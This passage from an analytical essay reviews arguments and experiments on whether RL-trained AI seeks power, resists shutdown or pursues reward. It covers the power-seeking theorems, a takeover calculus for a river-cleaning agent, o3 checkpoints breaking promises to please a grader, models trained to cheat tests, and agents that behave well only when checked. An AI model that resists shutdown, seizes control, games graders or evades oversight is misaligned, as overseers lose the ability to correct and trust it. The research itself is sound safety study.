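Marklund and colleagues' first theorem is stronger in this respect, because it limits the average result for every proxy that contains too little information. But it averages over true rewards that vary independently from one outcome or group to the next, and the high risk comes partly from assuming that independence. If human values follow simpler patterns, a proxy with the same number of bits could match them much more closely.

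Estimating the real probability would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simpler functions are more likely, since there is evidence that neural networks are biased towards them. This assumption would make a narrow spike less probable, but, as with AIXI's weights, which functions count as simple depends on the choice of universal computer. A useful estimate would therefore have to be based on the functions a particular training process tends to produce.

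## Why would a mismatch of goals turn into a conflict over control?

An agent can want something different from its designers without opposing them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them can get any topping by suggesting it. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Power becomes scarce only when they want different toppings and stop giving way. Then one friend can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't veto mushrooms.

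An imperfect reward can give an agent different goals from its designers, but that doesn't explain why the agent would resist them. The usual explanation is that staying in operation, having resources and being free from interference help with almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them even if it has no desire for power as such. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with an ordinary technological disaster. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it.

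### Means to almost any end

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains why it would resist being unplugged. A robot whose goal is to play good chess cannot play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Resources such as energy and matter help with nearly every goal, including chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless designers explicitly counteract them.

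Bostrom (2012) generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final goals. A reward maximiser fits this pattern because it has a reason to keep running and to prevent its designers from controlling it, whatever they meant the reward to encourage.

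But an agent with a reason to resist may still do better by not resisting. The chess robot loses a few games if people switch it off for one night, but they may scrap it if it fights them and loses.

### The power-seeking theorems

Several researchers have tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled an agent that moves resources between regions of a universe. The agent drains any region that doesn't matter to its goals if it can use the resources elsewhere. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved more general results for environments with a finite number of states, where each state has its own reward and the agent follows the best possible policy.

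They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average if someone picked its reward function at random:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

*R* is the random reward function and *V\** is the return from the best policy for *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

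Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets an average reward of 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay in the better of two states gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With ten states to choose from, the average is 10/11.

Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are best for "most" reward functions. They take a reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements make each action best. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where one path leads to shutdown and the other to a room with two places where it can stay. If the rewards are 3, 1 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to the three final states. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless life prefers shutdown only in the two cases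 where shutdown gets the 3. If the room had 99 places to stay, and all the rewards differed, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the arrangements.

The result about shutdown applies to agents with this endless patience. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 considers only the next state, so if the room has a single entrance, shutdown is as likely to be best as entering the room. Another of the theorems holds for any γ, but only if the larger branch contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller one.

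Optimal behaviour can also lead to a state with less power than the alternative. In one small environment, Turner and colleagues compare a move to a state with a power of 3/4 and a move to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the higher-power state is best for only a third of random reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

Real agents are rarely optimal, and Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent agent would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and requires only that changing some setting can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a program that chooses A if its setting is 1 and B if its setting is from 2 to 6 is retargetable, but one that always chooses A is not. For most settings, retargetable decision-makers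 end up in the larger set of outcomes. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that this tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake, and that useful training processes are often retargetable.

### Does counting reward functions predict anything?

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims: power would help agents with many goals, agents will pursue some power, and agents will pursue so much power that they permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his own case. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The power-seeking theorems mainly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Turner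 and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

A second objection is that training doesn't rearrange rewards at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of this person's values would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean they help her by luck. Likewise, the 1% in the fork example is not the probability that a trained agent would accept shutdown. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

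Thorstad also proposes replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, which would make the danger easy to avoid. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but then the number of states shouldn't have mattered for shutdown either. I think Thorstad's objection to counting states succeeds, because how likely an agent is to accept shutdown can't depend on how finely somebody divides up the alternatives.

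These criticisms weaken Dewey's argument less, because AI-RL's goal isn't drawn at random. An agent whose only goal is reward would rather keep receiving it, and seeing this doesn't require counting reward functions.

### Slight and strong misalignment

Almost any agent will be misaligned to some degree. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, which is an undesirable goal but wouldn't lead it to overthrow anyone. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough to do so. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

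An invented example shows the difference. An agent can clean 100 rivers by working with people, or 10,000 if it takes over the world. If it tries to take over and fails, people switch it off and it cleans none. Let *H* be the value it gives to the rivers it would clean peacefully, *S* the value of those it would clean after a takeover, and *C* the harm it sees in disempowering people. It will attempt a takeover if its chance of success *p* satisfies

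$$p\,(S-C) > H$$

Suppose the designers value each river at 1 and would count disempowerment as a loss of 20,000.

| Agent | *H* | *S* | *C* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the designers' values | 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Never tries |
| Values rivers 10% too highly | 110 | 11,000 | 20,000 | Never tries |
| Cares too little about disempowerment | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
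| Values rivers ten times too highly | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| Doesn't care about disempowerment at all | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 1% |

The agent in the second row is like the one that overvalues tea: its values are wrong, but it behaves as if they were right. However, a small error can become unsafe as the agent becomes more capable. If a takeover would let this agent clean 30,000 rivers, it would attempt one even with a chance of success below 1%. An agent with exactly the designers' numbers would also try if the chance were above 1%, which suggests that a fixed exchange rate between rivers and human control is a poor description of what the designers want.

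Thorstad considers three reasons to expect strong misalignment. First, designers may reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Second, a goal may generalise badly. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys as well, and then collected keys and ignored the chests. Third, people may fail to notice a bad goal, especially if the agent has a reason to hide it.

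Thorstad replies that the recorded cases are far less extreme than a takeover, and that many involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a badly specified request, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do after long training in which harmful shortcuts earned reward, because Thorstad changed only the prompt.

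Thorstad's argument faces a more direct reply if the agent is a reward maximiser. AI-RL's formula contains only reward, so it gives human control no weight except as something that affects reward. That is catastrophic underweighting by definition, however well the agent understands morality. Thorstad's best response would be that nobody has shown that training produces such an agent, and that the power-seeking theorems don't show it either.

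People who take instrumental convergence seriously disagree about how likely disaster is. In his 2022 thesis, Turner gave about a 70% chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he raised this to more than 10% a year later.

### What would make an agent fight for control

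In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that some incentive to seek power isn't enough to make an agent try to seize it. The agent's choice also depends on how its best plan for seizing power compares with its best peaceful alternative, including what it would have to do along the way and what would happen if the plan failed.

An agent's planning horizon can by itself determine whether a mismatch of goals leads the agent to seek control. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help, but the agent has no time to break into other machines and use them. An agent that has to help a company grow over five years would have enough time to do this. Designers could create a long horizon by accident, for instance if an agent learns to be harmless and takes this to include minimising harm in the distant future.

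Whether the agent attempts a takeover also depends on how much it still has to gain. Suppose the river agent wants only 100 clean rivers and expects to get 95 by working with people. Even if it doesn't care about human control, it needs a 95% chance of success before a takeover is worthwhile. If it puts a small value on human control, say a *C* of 10, it will never try, because a successful takeover would be worth only 90.

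This protection is weaker if the agent also wants to be as sure as possible that its 100 rivers stay clean. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance. An agent that guards its reward signal indefinitely is an extreme case, because it already gets the maximum reward at each step and fights only to keep it. But Thorstad notes that Gallow doesn't think a preference for keeping options open leads directly to disempowering people, because a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

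Tarsney shows that different goals call for different kinds of power. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the rest at about 8%. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster does better with the first kind, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that wants only one particular outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. So we can't say which kind offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

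The ambiguity disappears when an agent could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already had very good prospects without seizing it or would lose a great deal by seizing it. He thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents do when many of them keep each other in check.

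Carlsmith similarly argues that an agent's decision to seek control depends on its odds of winning. If it could take over easily and in many ways, it could choose a method that didn't violate its scruples, and a small benefit would be enough to make takeover worthwhile. If it might well lose, its scruples and what it could expect to gain peacefully matter much more. He compares this with crime, which societies limit both by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong.

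An easy takeover is far from inevitable. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligent agent to arrive in a world that already contains many slightly weaker AI systems, some of which people could use to improve security and monitor the new agent. But human control would then also depend on those systems, which could join the agent or stop following instructions.

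## Do agents trained on reward come to pursue reward?

Training adjusts a network's parameters until the network earns high reward. Nobody writes in a formula like AI-RL's, which contains only reward. The network could earn high reward while pursuing any of several goals, or by following habits with no goal behind them. The classic argument assumes that training produces an agent that wants reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, whose power-seeking theorems appear in the previous section, argued that this assumption is usually wrong.

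### Reward as reinforcement

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network was recognising rubbish, reaching for it and steering towards the bin, so training makes those computations more likely next time. The network was probably not computing anything about the button, so training doesn't strengthen any interest in the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor. If by then it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button.

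In Turner's account, reward shapes an agent's goals but doesn't have to be one of them. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting reward over finishing the task when it could not do both.

Turner disputes the common argument that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want it. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their overriding aim. Selection also can't separate reward from whatever always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a certain spot, and that spot has the only red object in the building, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the spot and for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that an RL algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores everything. Turner says that if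 these theorems applied to people, anyone's brain would eventually make them travel across the world to take cocaine.

Turner limited his argument to policy gradient methods and accepts that AIXI would maximise reward. But even a simple training method can produce a network that plans, and the method alone doesn't determine what the network plans for. Language models raise a bigger difficulty, because Turner's robot starts out with no thoughts about its training, whereas a pretrained language model has read a great deal about RL, benchmarks and test scripts. It may reason about its grader (the person, program or model that scores its output) from the start of RL, and if this reasoning helps, training will strengthen it. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had missed this possibility, and that the question "comes down to empirics".

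### Quick learners and human beings

Cohen replied to Turner that no agent could earn far more reward than people do without trying to. His reply relies on the agent from his six assumptions, which has to work out quickly what earns points in each new video game.

An agent trained on a long series of unrelated games would certainly have to model its reward, but it is less clear whether it would want reward for its own sake. A new employee quickly learns what the boss pays for, but may do it to feed a family rather than for the money itself. Still, this kind of training weakens Turner's point about red objects, because very few things accompany reward in every game. Two that do are winning and doing what the game's makers intended. Language models may also have to guess less than Cohen's agent, since the prompt usually states the task.

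Both sides use humans as an example, since human brains learn partly from reward signals. Turner thinks that most people avoid wireheading because they have learned to care about other things, such as their dogs, and don't want to stop caring about them. He concedes that people also care somewhat about pleasure. He thinks most would choose the enjoyment of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza they wouldn't enjoy. Seth Herd, in his answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, expects any RL agent capable enough to be dangerous to pursue reward even more than people do, unless somebody builds it very carefully to avoid this.

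de Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, compares reward to the image on the retina. The image is evidence about how far away an object is, and reward is evidence about how valuable something is. A person who knows that they are looking at an optical illusion can discount it, and could discount a manufactured reward in the same way. An agent like this, in Cohen's magic-box example, would learn from the piece of paper that the camera can be fooled, and would go on wanting a high number on the box. Cohen's agent draws the opposite lesson because the only thing it is trying to predict and increase is the reward it receives.

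So the dispute is about whether training gives an agent an idea of value for which reward is only evidence. The human case doesn't settle this for machines, because hardly anyone has had easy access to their own reward signal, and some of those who come closest, through drugs, become addicted.

### A goal that is neither reward nor the designers' aim

Even if Turner is right, an agent could end up with the wrong goal through goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known examples. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. A program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which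 hospital had taken an X-ray.

Suppose someone tests three agents on the coin game. One wants coins, as the designers intended, one has learned to run right, and one wants reward. All three know the rules of each level.

| Level | Wants coins | Runs right | Wants reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on the right, coin scores | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Coin on the left, coin scores | Gets the coin | Misses the coin | Gets the coin |
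| Coin on the left, only a gem in the middle scores | Gets the coin | Misses the coin | Gets the gem |

A tester can identify an agent that has only learned to run right by moving the coin. But to distinguish an agent that wants coins from one that wants reward, the tester has to change what earns reward. Ordinary training never does this, because designers reward what they want as well as they can.

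An agent with a misgeneralised goal would not match Dewey's description, and would not value a high reward signal for its own sake. It could still come into conflict with its designers for the reasons in the previous section. It might even want control of its reward process, because further training could replace its goal, so reward tampering doesn't prove that an agent values reward itself.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

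The July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI gives language models the kind of test that the last row of the table describes for the coin game. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they change what the model believes the grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

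The experimenters gave the model the new belief through synthetic document finetuning rather than in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize a prompt as a test. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized the test and handed in the code that users would prefer. In synthetic document finetuning, another language model writes thousands of invented memos, news articles, style guides and academic papers from a world in which some claim is true, and the experimenters train the model on these documents as if they were ordinary text. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, never how AI systems respond, so the model can't simply imitate behavior it has read about in them.

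At first the researchers changed one belief at a time, which didn't work. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they taught it that EU law required a certain style of code, it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. So they began to instil two opposed beliefs together. In one copy of a model, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the Python language) and users prefer explicit loops. In the other copy, these preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions:

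$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

Here *R* is the share of answers that use comprehensions. If the first copy of a model uses them in 70% of answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would favour users. Teaching each belief took about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (short pieces of text). The researchers also trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

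They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When neither party was the grader, the gap changed little. This matters because if later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, the other gaps should have grown too.

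Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict over honesty. The model has made a promise to a supervisor that it can keep only by leaving its task unfinished. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learns the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
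|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint can clearly keep a promise, since it does so 91% of the time when it believes that this earns reward, even though the documents in that case present OpenAI's leadership as preferring the finished task. Before it saw any documents, it was already breaking its promise close to 87% of the time. The early checkpoint's rate fell well below its starting point with both sets of documents, possibly because both mention honesty so often, so the gap between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

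The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available parameters, and a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one. The cheating model had become much more responsive to what it believed about graders in general, including their taste in harmless matters of style, so it had learned more than a narrow habit like the coin agent's habit of running right.

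### How far the evidence goes

These results contradict the strongest reading of Turner's objection, that trained models would rarely have thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. They fit his later view that whether a model pursues reward depends on the model and its training. But they don't establish Dewey's premise that reward is the agent's final goal, because Højmark and colleagues' measure counts both what they call terminal reward-seeking, in which the model wants approval as an end in itself, and instrumental reward-seeking, in which it wants approval in order to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification.

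The o3 checkpoints come from a run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so they are not the model that people used. The researchers chose tasks where they expected a strong effect, since developers train models heavily on coding and code usually comes with tests. They make no claim about other settings, and note that a model might think about graders while programming but not in conversation. The trend in o3 was also stronger on some evaluations than on others. Because OpenAI builds the grader, a model might also take the grader's preferences as the company's real instructions. That could explain part of the result for OpenAI's leadership, but it doesn't explain well why the model sided with the grader against users.

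There has been one failed replication. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. It was a training-course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but vigji published the code and all the results. Both findings may be right if RL produces reward-seeking only under certain conditions.

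Other evidence suggests that o3 is not a special case. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When its researchers altered the network's activity along that representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This suggests that thoughts about the grader helped the model score well, in which case training would strengthen them.

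### When would training favour reward-seeking?

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to ask this question. On any task, an agent either reasons about how to get reward, with probability *p*, or relies on skills specific to that kind of task. If reward-seeking earns $s_R$ on average and the local skills earn $s_L$, then

$$\text{expected reward} = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

Training raises *p* while $s_R$ is greater than $s_L$, and improves each kind of skill in proportion to how often the agent uses it. Suppose reward-seeking earns 0.9, local skills earn 0.5, and *p* starts at 1%. The local skills then get 99% of the practice. If they catch up before *p* has grown much, training stops favouring reward-seeking, which stays rare. Reward-seeking can become dominant on a single kind of task if its lead is large and the local skills improve slowly, or if the two start level but reward-seeking improves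 much faster.

More kinds of task change the outcome. Skill at one game may be useless in another, while the habit of asking what the grader wants could help in all of them. Take the extreme case, in which the habit transfers completely and local skills don't transfer at all. Let *G* be the lead of reward-seeking on one kind of task, multiplied by the learning rate and added up over training until the local skills catch up. The number of kinds of task, *N*, at which reward-seeking takes over is then roughly

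$$N \approx \frac{1}{p\,G}$$

With *G* = 10, the threshold depends on the starting probability as follows:

| Reward-seeking at the start | Kinds of task needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 |

Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start thus only delays it until training is ten times as varied. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its simulations, where the threshold is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The result also holds, with more noise, when tasks vary in difficulty and in similarity to each other. If real training works roughly this way, developers who add new kinds of task to make their models more general are also making reward-seeking more likely. It would also explain how one model could show the effect and another not, though nobody has shown that this is the difference between o3 and Olmo.

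The toy model makes the strong assumptions that an agent either seeks reward or does not, and that practising a task in good faith never makes the agent better at that task when it is reasoning about reward. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The same is true of trying to do what the user asked. Varied training favours anything that works everywhere, so it gives reward-seeking an advantage over honest effort only if reward-seeking also earns more reward. It will earn more wherever the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted.

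When honest effort and reward-seeking earn the same reward, their starting shares decide which one comes to dominate. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers several motives competing within one model. Training strengthens each motive in proportion to how often it occurs and how far its reward is above average. Suppose that at the start 6% of attempts succeed through honest effort, 4% succeed through reward-seeking, and 90% fail. Both successful motives earn the same reward, but honest effort occurs more often and so gets larger updates. In the idealised version of the toy model, by the time only 1% of attempts fail, about 91% are honest and 8% are reward-seeking. Swapping the starting shares would swap the final ones. The success rate alone would not distinguish the two runs.

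This gives some support to the hope that a language model which starts out imitating decent people will stay decent through RL. But that starting point protects less when cheating earns more reward than honesty. Geodesic also describes an agent that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could cheat on all of them. If cheating is rare enough at first, the agent learns the honest solution, but further training eventually moves it to cheating. Luck in the first few steps can also push a run toward either honesty or cheating. A related essay, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argues more generally that RL can only reward or penalize the motives a model tries out.

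None of these models has been fitted to the training of a leading language model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is a step towards doing so. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which the researchers tested on real RL training of several models. With such measurements, developers could find out whether and why a particular run rewards thoughts about the grader, instead of arguing from toy examples.

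### Wanting a good score and wanting control of the score

The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to please its grader, but it didn't try to take the grader over. A commenter on *Physics of RL* illustrates the difference with an agent whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent might seize its own reward signal and defend it forever. It might instead leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise on pain of death, which would satisfy the reward function exactly as written. Both are disasters, and both could involve careful planning, but only the first agent tries to change the reward process. The post's reply is that a reward-seeker could also behave perfectly well if it asked itself what a good grader would reward.

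The period over which an agent cares about reward matters as much as what it is willing to do to get it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that training could favour because each leads to behaviour that training reinforces. The classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward with the present one. A short episode, such as Carlsmith's ten-minute coding task, limits what the agent could gain from a takeover, but the agent might regard its whole period of use as one episode. Dewey's agent, which adds up reward over its entire life, is a reward-seeker with a very long episode. An agent could also care only about the return on its present action. Takeover would be nearly impossible for such an agent, since no single action would be enough.

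An agent that wants reward only for the current episode should be fairly easy to detect. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its training inside a sealed system. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to release it, because it doesn't care what happens after the episode. In practice, it might not believe the offer. Because it cares only about the current episode, it would probably also be a decent monitor of other copies of itself. If it earned reward for reporting a copy's misconduct, it would have nothing to gain by keeping quiet.

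After release, a reward-seeker may have no reward to seek. Redwood Research thinks it may well act as if it were still in training, because it can't be sure that training has ended. Developers might keep training it on its real work. This would keep its behaviour in line with whatever they reward, but would also give it a lasting reward signal to pursue.

Redwood Research uses the term "influence-seeking" for the motive closest to a lasting wish for control. An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping what the released model does, and will give up reward now to do so. It would pass the honest test, because misbehaving there could lead developers to discard it. Training could produce an influence-seeker by accident. If developers use such tests to find a reward-seeker and then train against what they find, they may remove it, or they may select for a motive that makes the model behave well whenever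 someone might be checking.

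## Does the gap between reward and intention grow with capability in experiments?

Dewey's argument assumes that a more intelligent agent is also better at earning reward without doing what its designers want. Experimenters can test this by giving agents of different abilities the same proxy reward and comparing them on a held-back score that stands in for the true reward. The results depend on what makes an agent more capable (a larger network, longer training, a wider search or a newer generation of model) and on how hard the task is.

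### Larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained RL agents in simulations of motorway traffic, Covid restrictions and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for training and kept the true reward for evaluation. Their main measure of capability was network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those, it fell suddenly at the size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

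In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a motorway. The true reward depends on how long everyone's journey takes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, but large ones learned to park on the slip road, which can score higher on the proxy. For example, if the 19 cars on the motorway travel at 60 mph when nobody merges, and all 20 travel at 50 mph when the agent's car merges, the average after merging is 50 mph. Parking gives an average of (19 × 60 + 0)/20 = 57 mph, although the agent's own passengers never arrive.

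A designer who had tested only the small networks would have had little warning. Checking that the two rewards usually rise and fall together would not have helped much either, because they did so in most of the cases Pan and colleagues studied.

But the true reward didn't fall with larger networks for the other four proxies. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards went up. Another *Riverraid* proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger networks didn't lower the true reward under this proxy, but longer training eventually did, so even within one game the result depended on whether capability was measured by network size or training length.

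One of the five failures is also debatable. The insulin proxy measured a patient's health risk, while the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient who pays for it. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive. Many patients would prefer the lower risk despite the higher cost. The researchers also chose proxies they knew to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary reward functions fail.

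### Searching harder

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied how strongly they optimised a language model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels.

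The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The distance *d* measures how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones:

$$d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score then follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, then with 1,000 answers to choose from, *d* is √(6.91 − 1.00), or 2.43, and the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.61), or about 0.95.

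| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the results well when they tested up to 60,000. For RL they fitted a similar curve, *d*(α − β ln *d*), which also rises and then falls.

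One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer described a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, slightly above the sponge, so the gold model was sometimes wrong too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

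Whether greater capability widened the gap depended on which model was more capable. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before the gold score fell. In the illustration, halving β to 0.125 would raise the gold score at 60,000 answers from 0.66 to 1.91, and the score would still be rising. Reward models also improved with more data, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they did little better than chance.

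A larger language model, however, did not exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This counts against a simple link between capability and over-optimisation, but they tested only two sizes. The drift penalty that developers use in RLHF also acted only like stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

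*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and that smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the distance at which the gold score starts to fall must depend on how many human comparisons went into the proxy, so designers can partly control how much optimisation is safe by collecting more comparisons.

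### Coding agents and their tests

Most recent measurements come from programming, where the proxy is a set of automated tests, which can be quite loose. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug fixes, and found that the tests for 14 of them accepted a wrong patch. Among tasks that people rated equally difficult, AI models scored about 14 points higher on the loosely tested ones. Some of that difference probably comes from wrong patches, though a model can also write a wrong patch by mistake, without trying to exploit the tests.

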